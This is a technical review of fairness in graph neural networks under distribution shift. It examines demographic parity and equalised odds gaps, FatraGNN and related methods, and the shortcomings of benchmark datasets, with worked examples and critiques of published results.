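A network's accuracy on a test graph is an average over everyone in it, so the score can stay the same while predictions get better for one group of people and worse for another. Two common measures of fairness compare the groups directly. Both use a sensitive attribute $s$, such as race, sex or age, that divides people into two groups. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups in the share of members who receive the positive prediction:

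$$\Delta_{DP}=\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\big|$$

The equalised odds gap compares how often the predictions are correct. It does this separately for people whose true label is positive and people whose true label is negative, then averages the two differences:

$$\Delta_{EO}=\frac12\sum_{y=0}^{1}\big|P(\hat y=y\mid y,\,s=1)-P(\hat y=y\mid y,\,s=0)\big|$$

Suppose a network predicts who will repay a loan. Groups A and B are the same size, half the people in each repay, and within each group the network is as accurate on those who repay as on those who don't.

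| | Training graph | New graph |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group A | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy, group B | 80% | 70% |
| Accuracy, everyone | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, group A | 50% | 50% |
| Approved, group B | 50% | 50% |
| Demographic parity gap | 0 | 0 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0 | 20 points |

On the new graph, the network approves 70% of group B's good borrowers and 30% of its bad ones, or half the group overall. It approves 90% of group A's good borrowers and 10% of its bad ones, which is also half. Accuracy and demographic parity are unchanged, but a good borrower from group B is now three times as likely to be refused as one from group A.

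The demographic parity gap and the equalised odds gap can also each mislead on their own. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other repay their loans, a network that makes no mistakes has a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. Li and colleagues point out in their study of fairness under distribution shift that a network that is wrong about everyone has an equalised odds gap of zero.

### Why the gap can grow on a new graph

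The same study, which is the source of the job-recommendation example at the start, examines which properties of a graph make a network unfair. It assumes that the network begins by averaging each node's features with those of its neighbours. Let $p_i$ be the share of nodes in node $i$'s average, including $i$ itself, that belong to $i$'s own group, and let $q_i$ be the share that belong to the other group. The graph's imbalance, $u$, is the average of $|p_i-q_i|$.

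If a feature averages $\mu_1$ in one group and $\mu_0$ in the other, averaging over neighbours leaves a difference of about $u\,|\mu_1-\mu_0|$ between the groups. In the job-recommendation example, nine in ten neighbours came from a person's own group, so $u=0.8$. If nine in ten came from the other group, the two groups' averages would swap places, but $u$ would still be 0.8 and the network could tell the groups apart just as easily. Earlier work on fairness had treated only a high share of same-group links as a problem.

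Li and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let $\eta_y$ measure how far apart the two groups are among nodes with label $y$, after averaging. Precisely, it is the largest distance from any such node in one group to the nearest such node in the other. Then

$$\Delta_{EO}\le L_1L_2\,\frac{\eta_0+\eta_1}{2},\qquad \eta_y^2\approx\zeta\,(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2)+\zeta\,u^2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2$$

where $\zeta$ is the number of features and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are their variances within the groups. $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how strongly the two parts of the network can react to a small change in their input. A shift can therefore loosen the bound in two ways, by making the groups' features more different or their neighbourhoods less balanced.

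Even when the bound is loose enough to allow unfairness, a network may still be fair, because it may not use a difference that it could detect. The bound never reaches zero, because its first term remains even in a perfectly balanced graph. The proof overestimates this term, since averaging over a node and its $d$ neighbours should divide the variance by about $d+1$.

Experiments support the part about neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues rewired two graphs of defendants to produce versions with $u$ between 0 and 0.6. For most networks, the equalised odds gap was smallest when neighbourhoods were nearly balanced and grew with the imbalance in either direction. For most of the competing methods, accuracy tended to rise as people had more neighbours from their own group, because members of a group often share a label, which makes those neighbours useful for prediction. On these graphs, a shift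 towards more segregation therefore tended to make predictions both more accurate and less fair.

The difference in features is a poorer guide. Of the four unmodified test graphs of defendants, B3 has by far the smallest feature difference between the groups (0.03, compared with 0.21 to 0.24 on the others), but a GCN has its largest gaps on B3. Unbalanced neighbourhoods might explain this, but the published statistics for these graphs do not include $u$.

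### Four cells that can move separately

A second result concerns the change from the training graph to the test graph. Two labels and two groups make four cells, such as "group B, repays". If $a_{y,s}$ is the accuracy in a cell, then

$$\Delta_{EO}^{\text{test}}-\Delta_{EO}^{\text{train}}\ \le\ \sum_{y,s}\big|a_{y,s}^{\text{test}}-a_{y,s}^{\text{train}}\big|$$

In the loan example, all four cells move by 10 points, so the bound allows the gap to grow by 40 points, but it grows by only 20. (Li and colleagues leave out the factor of one half from the definition of the gap. With that factor, the bound would be exact here.) If accuracy had instead fallen by 10 points in every cell, the bound would be the same but the gap would have stayed at zero. Keeping every cell stable is thus enough to preserve fairness, but not necessary. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the four cells, so it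 can stay stable while they change.

Li and colleagues go on to bound the movement of each cell by a distance $\varepsilon_{y,s}$ between node representations. For every test node in a cell, they find the nearest training node in the same cell, and $\varepsilon_{y,s}$ is the largest of these distances. According to their theorem,

$$\Delta_{EO}^{\text{test}}-\Delta_{EO}^{\text{train}}\ \le\ L_2\sum_{y,s}\varepsilon_{y,s}$$

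This step needs an assumption that the theorem does not state. Suppose each cell contains two types of people, one that the network classifies correctly and one that it gets wrong, in a ratio of 80 to 20. On the new graph, the ratio is 90 to 10 in group A and 70 to 30 in group B. Every test node has an identical training node, so all the distances are zero and the theorem implies that the gap cannot grow. But these are the figures from the loan example, in which the gap grows by 20 points. The proof works only if the test nodes are spread evenly over the training nodes. A distance that compares whole distributions, including how common each type is, would avoid the problem.

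The analysis also assumes that there is no concept shift between the two graphs.

### People whose neighbours are unusual

Fairness can also change within a single graph, if the network makes predictions for people whose connections differ from those of most training nodes. In *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, Loveland and Koutra (2024) study local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that have the same label as the node. Accuracy tends to drop for nodes whose level of local homophily is rare in training, and they ask whether it drops more for some groups than for others.

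Their theory uses an extreme training set in which label and group always coincide, so that every node with label 0 belongs to group 0 and every node with label 1 to group 1. The network adds up the features of a node and its $d$ neighbours and applies one set of weights. It then classifies two test nodes that both have label 0 but belong to different groups. Both have a local homophily of $h+\alpha$, where $h$ is the level in the graph as a whole. The difference between their expected scores for the correct label is

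$$\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{\mu_s^2}{\mu_l^2+\mu_s^2}\cdot\frac{1+d(2h+2\alpha-1)}{1+d(2h-1)}$$

The first factor is the share of training nodes with label 0. The second depends on how clearly the features reveal the group ($\mu_s$) compared with the label ($\mu_l$). The third depends on how strong the neighbours' signal is at the test node compared with its usual strength. The next table gives the formula's values for $h=0.6$ and $d=10$, with the first two factors each equal to one half.

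| Local homophily of the test nodes | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 (as in the graph as a whole) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | −0.42 |

A negative value means that the network favours the node from group 1. Loveland and Koutra conclude from the formula that the difference grows as local homophily moves away from the usual level. The table shows this only for nodes with more same-label neighbours than usual. For nodes with fewer, the difference first shrinks to zero and then grows in the opposite direction. The network is also unfair at the usual level, where $\alpha=0$. The theory does establish that how the network treats the two groups can depend heavily on a person's neighbours, even if its weights stay fixed.

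Loveland and Koutra compared an ordinary split of each of three datasets about people with a split whose test set consists mostly of nodes with unusual local homophily. The table shows the change in the demographic parity gap in percentage points, averaged over seven networks. The distance column shows how much local homophily differs between training and test nodes.

| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Distance | Change in gap |
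|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-Penn94-Fair | A student's main subject | Gender | 0.037 | −3.4 |
| Tolokers-Fair | Whether a crowdworker is banned | Language | 0.082 | +8.6 |
| Pokec-Fair | Occupation | Gender | 0.179 | +13.6 |

The order of the datasets fits the theory, but there are only three of them. Loveland and Koutra call the relation nearly linear, but the gap grows about five times as fast per unit of distance between the first two datasets as between the last two.

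The scores are also relative. Loveland and Koutra subtract the gap of a plain network that ignores the edges, to isolate the effect of the graph. On Pokec-Fair, the GCN's gap is 34 points smaller than the plain network's under the ordinary split and 22 points smaller under the unusual one. That counts as a 12-point increase in unfairness, but it could also arise if the plain network's gap shrank and the GCN's did not change. With that caveat, fairness worsened on Pokec-Fair even when accuracy held steady. Relative to the plain network, five of the seven networks had a level or improved F1 score but a wider parity gap.

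A second experiment rewired the edges to control overall homophily. Moving to unusual test nodes increased the relative gap by 8.8 points on average when most nodes had many same-label neighbours, but reduced it by 5.4 points when most had few. The people most at risk seem to be those with mixed connections in a network where most others connect to people who share their label. The formula does not predict this. With ten neighbours and a typical homophily of 0.77, the average the rewiring aimed for, it gives a smaller difference for such people unless fewer than about 13% of their neighbours share their label.

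Four of the seven networks in these experiments use training methods designed for fairness. On the three original datasets, their relative gap grew by 7.8 points on average, compared with 4.1 for the other three networks. On the rewired graphs, their gap shrank by 1.8 points, while the gap for the other three networks grew by 6.4.

### A method for accuracy, measured for fairness

Neither study discussed so far shows what happens to fairness when researchers train a model specifically for accuracy on new graphs. Li and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because their experiments include EERM, the method that trains on artificially altered copies of a graph. They divided a network of defendants into communities, trained on the largest (B0, with 4,686 people) and tested on four others. The task is to predict the bail decision, and race is the sensitive attribute. The table gives averages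 over five runs in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Test graph | Accuracy: GCN | Accuracy: EERM | Parity gap: GCN | Parity gap: EERM | Odds gap: GCN | Odds gap: EERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 72.93 (4.06) | 73.25 (1.40) | 4.58 (0.78) | 8.85 (2.57) | 10.19 (2.30) | 10.93 (2.38) |
| B2 | 69.88 (0.45) | 70.20 (0.12) | 6.91 (0.58) | 8.31 (0.50) | 8.68 (0.20) | 6.29 (0.12) |
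| B3 | 68.56 (4.20) | 70.69 (5.42) | 12.72 (2.44) | 5.64 (3.49) | 14.15 (3.09) | 4.65 (1.21) |
| B4 | 69.43 (0.48) | 70.90 (1.36) | 4.49 (1.13) | 7.23 (0.26) | 8.74 (1.62) | 9.04 (0.86) |

EERM was more accurate than the GCN on all four graphs, but it was not reliably fairer. Its demographic parity gap was larger on three of the graphs, and its equalised odds gap was larger on two.

Some of these differences are small relative to the spreads. If a clear difference is one of more than twice its standard error, as in the comparison of methods on GOOD's leaderboard, EERM is clearly more accurate only on B4. All four differences in demographic parity are clear, three against EERM and one in its favour. The equalised odds gap clearly falls on B2 and B3, and its two increases are well within the noise. So only demographic parity supports the claim that EERM makes predictions less fair, and that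 measure can also rise when predictions improve, if the two racial groups differ in how often they get bail.

Li and colleagues, however, write that EERM classifies better than the methods designed for fairness but is less fair than those methods on every test graph, because it cannot learn fair representations. EERM is more accurate than all five fairness methods, but on each graph at least one of them has a higher ROC-AUC. The fairness claim is right for B2 and B4, and almost right for B1, where one fairness method has a larger parity gap than EERM. It is wrong for B3, where EERM has smaller gaps of both kinds than two of the five.

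A second dataset contains credit card users, again divided into communities, with age as the sensitive attribute and credit risk as the label. EERM is again more accurate than the GCN on all four test graphs, but this time it also has a smaller parity gap on all four and a smaller odds gap on three. On the graph C2, for example, the parity gap is 4.2 points for EERM and 8.7 for the GCN. Most of these differences are unclear because the GCN's gaps vary a lot between runs. Its parity gap on C3 averages 9.5 points with a standard deviation of 10.1.

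SAGM, a method developed for images, is the only other one in the comparison that aims at accuracy under distribution shift. It has a smaller equalised odds gap than the GCN on all nine test graphs, including one from the social network Pokec on which EERM was too demanding to train. Its parity gap is smaller on seven graphs, and its accuracy is higher on eight. The results for EERM and SAGM show that the effect of training for robustness on fairness varies with the graph and the measure, and they do not suggest that such training generally harms fairness.

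Two methods are also a small sample, and the comparison leaves out IRM, VREx, GroupDRO and all methods that extract an invariant subgraph. Its tables cover only the test graphs, so they show which network is fairer after the shift but not how much the shift widened the gaps.

A plain network that doesn't use the edges had a smaller equalised odds gap than the GCN on all four graphs of defendants, which also supports the idea that message passing contributes to unfairness. However, the plain network was 2 to 8 points less accurate.

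### If the groups were the environments

One can reasonably argue that invariant learning should make networks fair. If the environments are racial groups, a method that ignores whatever varies between environments ought to ignore race. Arjovsky and colleagues end the paper that introduced IRM with an imagined conversation between two students, one of whom proposes treating groups as environments, so that the best way to treat people with similar relevant features is the same in every group. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* makes a similar case for graphs, where a fair model has to work for every value of the sensitive attribute just as a robust one has to work in every domain. It adds that links between people make the task harder because bias can spread along them.

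Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, work out which kind of fairness each method would give. IRM looks for a representation $\Phi$ with

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,e_1]=\mathbb E[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h,\,e_2]$$

for every value $h$ and every pair of environments. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are groups of people and $\Phi$ is a risk score, the condition means that a score of 0.7 corresponds to the same share of positive labels in both groups. In fairness research this is group sufficiency, or equal calibration. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) draws the same connection. Other methods correspond to other criteria.

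| Equal in all environments | Method | Fairness criterion if environments are groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive labels at each score | IRM | Equal calibration |
| Predictions, for each true label | Alignment within classes | Equalised odds |
| Predictions overall | DANN | Demographic parity |
| Average loss | VREx | Equal loss |

The correspondence is not exact for IRMv1, the practical version of IRM. According to Creager and colleagues, its penalty reduces differences in calibration if the representation is a single number. For graph data, CIA is the nearest match to equalised odds. It aligns nodes of the same class across environments.

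These criteria conflict as soon as the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of positive labels. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves this with two equations. Let $x$ be the average score of people with negative labels and $y$ that of people with positive labels, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups, as equalised odds for scores requires. If the scores are also calibrated, the average score in each group must equal its base rate. With base rates of 60% and 30%, this gives

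$$0.6\,y+0.4\,x=0.6,\qquad 0.3\,y+0.7\,x=0.3$$

The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. A network that makes mistakes has to give up one of the two criteria. Suppose, for instance, that it is right about 80% of the people in each of the four cells, so that the equalised odds gap is zero:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive labels | 60% | 30% |
| Positive predictions | 56% | 38% |
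| Positive predictions that are correct | 86% | 63% |

Equalised odds holds, but the demographic parity gap is 18 points and a positive prediction is much less reliable for group B. IRM would penalise this network if the groups were used as environments, but alignment within classes would not. A user therefore cannot infer from the label "invariant" which kind of fairness to expect.

### When the environments are something else

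In most graph benchmarks, the environments are universities, languages, years or, for EERM, artificial copies of one graph. A network can be invariant across these environments and still treat groups within them differently. For example, if group membership predicts the label equally well at every university, it is a stable feature by the definition of invariant learning, and the invariance requirement gives no reason to discard it.

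GroupDRO has the same limitation, because the worst environment may not correspond to a disadvantaged group. For example, if two cities each have equal numbers of people from groups A and B, and the network is 90% accurate for A and 70% for B in both, its accuracy is 80% in each city. GroupDRO then sees no difference between the cities and does not address the gap between the groups. If the groups themselves were the environments, it would give more weight to group B.

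Creager and colleagues' results on recognising toxic online comments suggest that this choice matters. The comments are grouped by the identities they mention, and the main measure is accuracy in the worst group. ERM scored 61.6% in the worst group and 92.0% on average. GroupDRO, which was given the group labels, scored 69.8% and 89.0%. Creager and colleagues' own method, EIIL, which infers environments from the mistakes of an ordinary network much as GALA does, scored 67.0% and 90.5%. All three methods used worst-group accuracy to choose their settings, so even EIIL needed group labels for validation.

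Inferring environments helped far more in another test, where the group itself was the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues altered a census dataset with four groups defined by race and sex. In two of the groups, 94% of people had high incomes in the training data and 6% did in the test data, and the other two groups had the reverse. ERM's test accuracy was 31.1%, and EIIL's was 78.8%. EIIL's scores were also much better calibrated on the test data than those of ARL, a fairness method that, like EIIL, doesn't use group labels. A method that discards unstable features can thus reduce reliance on race or sex if their relation to the label is unstable. Fewer errors on new data would not remove discrimination that comes from the choice of what to predict or the way the data were collected, and Creager and colleagues warn that much discrimination has sources like these.

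### When robust accuracy does require fairness

For one causal structure there is a firmer connection. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider inputs that the label and the sensitive attribute produce together, as when pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. They ask what happens if the link between label and sex changes while everything else stays the same. The average loss on a new distribution is then

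$$R=\sum_{y}P(y)\big[P(s=0\mid y)\,R_{0y}+P(s=1\mid y)\,R_{1y}\big]$$

where $R_{sy}$ is the loss in the cell with group $s$ and label $y$, and only the weights $P(s\mid y)$ change. If the two groups have equal losses for each label, the weights make no difference and the overall loss is constant. Fairness in the sense of equalised odds therefore guarantees robustness to this kind of shift. The formula also works in reverse, since only equal losses keep the total constant for *every* choice of weights.

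In the loan example, accuracy was still 80% on the new graph only because the groups were equally large. If the next graph had four people from group B for every one from A, accuracy would fall to 74% without any change in the cells. Accuracy that holds up however the groups are mixed would be strong evidence of fairness, unlike accuracy on a single new graph.

Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best predictor with constant loss satisfies equalised odds but violates demographic parity whenever label and group are correlated. They tested these ideas on X-rays, with training data in which women made up 90% of the pneumonia patients and 10% of the healthy ones. An ordinary network did best on data like the training data but deteriorated quickly as the link between sex and disease weakened or reversed. A penalty designed for robustness came closer to equalised odds than one designed for equalised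 odds. This is probably because the equalised-odds penalty has to split each small batch of training images by label before comparing the sexes, which leaves few images for each comparison. Both penalties require data on each patient's sex during training.

The result depends on the direction of cause and effect. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) examines counterfactually fair predictors, whose output would not change if a person's sensitive attribute had been different. Counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity when no open path in the causal graph links the attribute to the parts of the input it does not cause, and to equalised odds when all such open paths run through the label. Li and colleagues assume that the input graph causes the labels, the opposite of the X-ray case, so the theorem of Makar and D'Amour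 does not apply to their setting.

The formula holds the loss in each cell fixed while the mix of groups changes, but in connected data the loss can change too. In a social network, a different mix of groups also gives people different neighbours, which changes the input a GNN uses to classify them. A GNN that satisfied equalised odds on one graph may therefore violate it on the next.

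## How can a graph neural network be made fair on graphs it has not seen?

Differences in features and unbalanced neighbourhoods can both make a network unfair, so Li and colleagues designed a training method, FatraGNN, that exaggerates them. It creates biased graphs from the training graph and teaches the network to treat people in them as it treats people in the original. It needs no data from the graphs the network will later run on.

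### FatraGNN: training on exaggerated bias

An encoder, which is a GNN, turns each node into a vector $z_i$, and a classifier predicts the label from that vector. Both train with the usual loss for two classes:

$$\mathcal L_c=-\mathbb E_i\big[y_i\log\hat y_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\big]$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability of the positive label. FatraGNN adds three parts to this.

The first is an adversary $\xi$ that tries to predict the sensitive attribute $s_i$ from $z_i$, while the encoder $\rho$ tries to prevent it:

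$$\min_\rho\max_\xi\ \mathbb E_i\big[s_i\log\xi(z_i)+(1-s_i)\log(1-\xi(z_i))\big]$$

An adversary that always gives a person's true group a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11. If the vectors contain no information about the group and the groups are equally large, its best strategy is to give everyone a probability of 0.5, which scores −0.69. Like DANN with groups as environments, this part is meant to produce demographic parity.

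Next, a generator makes biased graphs. Before training, it changes edges at random to make neighbourhoods less balanced. Suppose someone from group A has four neighbours from A and five from B, so that the average over the person and the neighbours includes five people from each group. Replacing three of the B neighbours with people from A raises the imbalance $u$ from 0 to 0.6. FatraGNN can also do the reverse. A small network $\Gamma$ then alters the node features $X$ to make the current model as unfair as possible on the changed edges $A'$:

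$$\max_\Gamma\ \Delta_{EO}\big(A',\Gamma(X)\big)-\tau\,\|\Gamma(X)-X\|_F^2$$

The second term keeps the new features close to the old ones, and $\tau$ sets its weight.

The last part aligns the four cells formed by label and group. For each cell, it compares the vectors $z_i$ of the original graph with the vectors $z'_j$ of the generated one, and the encoder learns to maximise their cosine similarity:

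$$\max_\rho\ \sum_{y,s}\ \mathbb E_{i,j}\,\frac{z_i^\top z'_j}{\|z_i\|\,\|z'_j\|}$$

In each training round, FatraGNN first updates the adversary and then updates the encoder against it. It then updates the encoder and classifier for accuracy, followed by the feature generator, and finally the encoder for alignment. It switches to another set of changed edges every ten rounds.

Like EERM, FatraGNN is based on the assumption that its changes to the graph do not alter the true labels. As evidence, Li and colleagues show that the equalised odds gap on the generated graphs grew during training while accuracy hardly fell.

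Alignment with generated graphs helps only if it carries over to real ones. The similarity between the training graph of defendants and the four test graphs, combined over the four cells, was between 3.81 and 3.89 out of 4. It was already between 3.73 and 3.85 without the generator and the alignment, so there was little room for improvement. The score is also high if all vectors point in nearly the same direction, regardless of cell. It ignores the vectors' lengths, although the bound that motivates the method depends on distances.

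### Results on defendants, borrowers and Pokec

The table gives averages over the four test graphs of defendants (Bail-Bs), and results for models trained on one part of the social network Pokec and tested on another. The Pokec task is to predict a user's field of work, with region as the sensitive attribute. NIFTY, EDITS, FairVGNN and CAF are fairness methods for graphs, and RFR is a method for fairness under distribution shift developed for other kinds of data. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

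| Method | Bail-Bs: accuracy | Bail-Bs: parity gap | Bail-Bs: odds gap | Pokec: accuracy | Pokec: parity gap | Pokec: odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no edges | 64.7 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 52.7 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| GCN | 70.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 54.8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| EERM | 71.3 | 7.5 | 7.7 | – | – | – |
| SAGM | 70.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 58.8 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| FairVGNN | 68.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 60.8 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
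| NIFTY | 66.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 58.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| EDITS | 69.7 | 4.0 | 5.2 | – | – | – |
| CAF | 68.8 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 59.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| RFR | 69.4 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 57.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| FatraGNN | 72.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 62.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

FatraGNN has the best average in every column. It also does best in these measures on each individual graph of defendants, except that RFR has a smaller parity gap on B3. On the credit card data, FatraGNN's gaps average 0.8 points for parity and 0.9 for odds, compared with 2.8 and 2.4 for the best competitors. However, other methods have a higher ROC-AUC on three of the four credit card graphs.

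However, some of the published spreads can't be right. On B2, FatraGNN's parity gap averages 0.15 points over five runs, with a spread of 0.79. A gap can't be negative, so five gaps that average 0.15 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.34. Li and colleagues call the spreads variances in their text and standard deviations in their tables, but 0.79 is too large to be either. They may have averaged signed differences, which would let runs that favour opposite groups cancel out. The true gaps would then be larger than the reported ones.

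The ranking of methods raises another difficulty. Li and colleagues rank them by a combined score,

$$\text{accuracy}+\text{ROC-AUC}-\Delta_{DP}-\Delta_{EO}$$

summed over the test graphs. This treats a point of accuracy as worth exactly as much as a point of either gap, a choice that a court and a bank might make differently. It also rewards predictive performance twice. FairVGNN has larger gaps than NIFTY on the graphs of defendants but ranks three places higher. RFR ranks fourth there, although the formula applied to the published figures puts it second, with 531.6 against 524.6 for EDITS and 523.8 for CAF. FatraGNN is far ahead with 571.6, so the error doesn't affect its first place.

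Li and colleagues also tested FatraGNN with its parts removed one at a time, on Bail-Bs and on rewired versions of B1. Without the adversary, the encoder learned vectors that revealed the group, and predictions were less fair. Removing the generator or the alignment had a similar effect on fairness, as expected, because the alignment needs the generated graphs. A version that altered only the features, not the edges, did better than either of these, but performed poorly on test graphs whose neighbourhoods had a different balance.

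### Two successors

Li and colleagues later judged that FatraGNN's graphs were not realistic enough and that the method did too little to keep different cells apart. Their follow-up, *AuCoGNN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces the hand-written rules for changing edges with automated graph generation, and the alignment with a contrastive version that pulls some pairs of nodes together and pushes others apart. According to the abstract, the network maximises distances within the same cell and minimises those between different cells. This is probably a slip, because it would undo the effect of FatraGNN's alignment.

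The effect of pushing cells apart depends on which cells they are. Separating people who repay a loan from people who don't helps the classifier, but separating group A's repayers from group B's would make the groups easier to tell apart, which the adversary is meant to prevent.

FatraGNN trains on data that are more biased than the original. *DANCE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a different team, does the opposite by creating data that are difficult but unbiased. In the hidden space, where nodes are already vectors, it uses a form of Mixup that prioritises smaller groups. If 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, 81% of randomly chosen pairs consist of two people from A and only 1% of two people from B, so ordinary Mixup would create hardly any new examples of B. In the graph itself, DANCE uses adversarial training to find changes that make the examples harder while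 taking fairness into account.

DANCE's alignment is contrastive too, and prioritises negative pairs (those it pushes apart) whose members share a sensitive attribute. If one man repays his loan and another does not, the network has to separate them by a feature other than sex. Another loss decorrelates the part of the representation that predicts the label from the part that contains the sensitive attribute.

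Both papers report that their methods improve on earlier ones. One advantage of using harder but balanced data is that, unlike FatraGNN's approach, it doesn't require guessing the direction in which bias will grow. But FatraGNN's exaggerated graphs directly target two quantities that its theory links to unfairness.

### Fairness without sensitive labels

FatraGNN's adversary, generator and alignment all require the sensitive attribute of every training node. *fairGNN-WOD* (2025) calls this requirement impractical for most socially sensitive applications because of privacy, legal or regulatory restrictions. One workaround is to predict the missing attribute and then apply an ordinary fairness method, but wrong predictions can make the fairness constraint useless or harmful.

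*One Fits All* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes FairINV, which treats demographic groups as environments and infers them. Its first module divides the nodes to *maximise* the IRM penalty, which finds the groups across which the current network behaves least consistently. The second trains the network with a loss based on the variance between the inferred groups, much like VREx. Repeating the division gives several partitions, meant to represent several attributes, such as age and sex. A bank could then switch from fairness by age to fairness by sex without retraining its model.

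The inferred groups may not match the protected ones. For example, the division with the least consistent behaviour could separate people with many friends from people with few. Equal losses also don't guarantee demographic parity when the groups have different base rates. Zhu and colleagues formulate the problem for a single graph, aim at fairness across attributes, and make no claim about a shift from one graph to another. FairINV is therefore evidence that invariant learning can improve fairness within a graph, but not that the improvement holds on a new one.

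Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid inferring groups in *Grad2Fair*, which starts from the observation that the gradients of misclassified nodes can reveal the group. They generated seven datasets with increasingly strong links between group and label and trained a GCN on each. The difference between the two groups' average gradients, calculated only on misclassified nodes, had a correlation of 0.93 with the demographic parity gap.

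The gradients may separate the groups because they separate false positives from false negatives. For the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the network's output score is $\hat y-y$, which is above 0.5 for a false positive and below −0.5 for a false negative. In the most biased of the seven datasets, 86% of one group and 14% of the other have the positive label. A network that relies on the group predicts "positive" for the first and "negative" for the second, so its mistakes are false positives in the first group and false negatives in the second.

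If the label and the group are barely linked, this signal should disappear. On the German credit dataset, the gradients of the two groups hardly overlapped, but on Pokec-z, the part of Pokec used to train FatraGNN, they overlapped completely.

Grad2Fair first trains a network to exaggerate shortcuts, then trains the final network with more weight on certain nodes, chosen by their gradients. Zhu and colleagues report that Grad2Fair beats competing methods in most cases. It needs no sensitive labels for training or validation, but checking whether the finished model is fair still requires them for some of the people it is used on.

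### Datasets in which the edges add little

Bail, Credit and German, three of the most popular datasets in this field, were originally tables of people with no connections between them. Researchers added edges between people with similar features, so the edges largely repeat what the features already contain. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether graph methods gain anything from these edges. The table gives accuracy, with the demographic parity gap in brackets.

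| Dataset | Plain network | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 88.1 (0.8) | 84.5 (7.4) | 84.5 (7.3) | 77.7 (5.0) |
| Credit | 76.9 (2.3) | 73.6 (11.5) | 73.4 (4.4) | 73.5 (8.6) |
| German | 71.4 (7.3) | 71.5 (36.7) | 69.8 (1.8) | 70.4 (4.8) |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 (2.8) | 69.4 (4.8) | 66.0 (2.4) | 64.5 (3.5) |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 (6.6) | 70.2 (7.8) | 65.7 (5.8) | 65.6 (5.7) |
| NBA players | 67.3 (4.0) | 72.0 (2.0) | 70.3 (1.9) | 62.4 (6.2) |

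On Bail and Credit, the plain network is more accurate than all three GNNs and has the smallest parity gap. Qian and colleagues write that the plain network beats the two fairness methods on every measure, but on German both methods have smaller parity gaps. Edges help on the last three datasets, whose connections are real. The GCN is three to five points more accurate than the plain network on these datasets, but the fairness methods lose much of that gain, except for FairGNN on NBA players. Qian and colleagues therefore introduce new datasets whose edges contain useful information and, in the artificial ones, an adjustable amount of bias.

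These findings matter for FatraGNN because two of its three main tests use the Bail and Credit datasets. Li and colleagues split each dataset into communities, sets of nodes with many edges among them. If edges join similar people, this split amounts to grouping people by their features. The resulting graphs differ, but they share one source, one set of variables and one rule for drawing edges. Data from a court system in another state would probably differ in all three.

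The plain network is less accurate than the GCN on these communities, although it is more accurate on the complete dataset. Edges may be more useful for unfamiliar defendants. The small training set of about 2,300 people may also reduce the plain network's accuracy more than the GCN's.

Pokec is the only test with real friendships and two separately collected regions, but its labels are doubtful. Qian and colleagues criticise merging many fields of work into two classes. The version of Pokec-n listed in Sasaki (2025), *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, has exactly as many users and friendships as the one Li and colleagues used. In Sasaki's version, 6,299 users have both a known label and a known region, and 72% of them have the negative label. If Li and colleagues used the same labels, predicting "negative" for everyone would be more accurate than FatraGNN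 (62.0%) and would have fairness gaps of zero.

### Backbones and stopping points

A fairness result also depends on choices other than the fairness method. Sasaki combined eight methods, including ordinary training, with four backbones and three rules for when to stop training, and planned to run all 96 combinations on nine graphs. Three of the graphs are new and come from the knowledge graphs YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. In these three, the nodes are people, the edges are relationships such as parent and child, and the task is to predict a person's occupation. The largest has 1.1 million nodes.

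Backbones and stopping rules strongly affected the results, and the stopping rule often affected fairness more in the knowledge graphs than elsewhere. Methods that change the data before training tended to improve fairness, while methods that change the training itself tended to improve accuracy but sometimes reduced fairness. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) found that FairWalk and CrossWalk, which learn a separate vector for each node from random walks, achieved the best fairness. Such methods have no vectors for the nodes of a new graph, so they would have to be retrained on it.

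Accuracy and fairness conflicted more in the knowledge graphs than in the older datasets. Part of the conflict comes from differences in label rates between groups. In the Wikidata graph, 77% of the men and 21% of the women with known labels are politicians, so a network that made no mistakes would have a demographic parity gap of 56 points. On Bail, the gap would be 7.5 points, and more accurate models were often fairer too. All of Sasaki's tests randomly split the nodes of a single graph, so they don't show which combination would work well on another graph.

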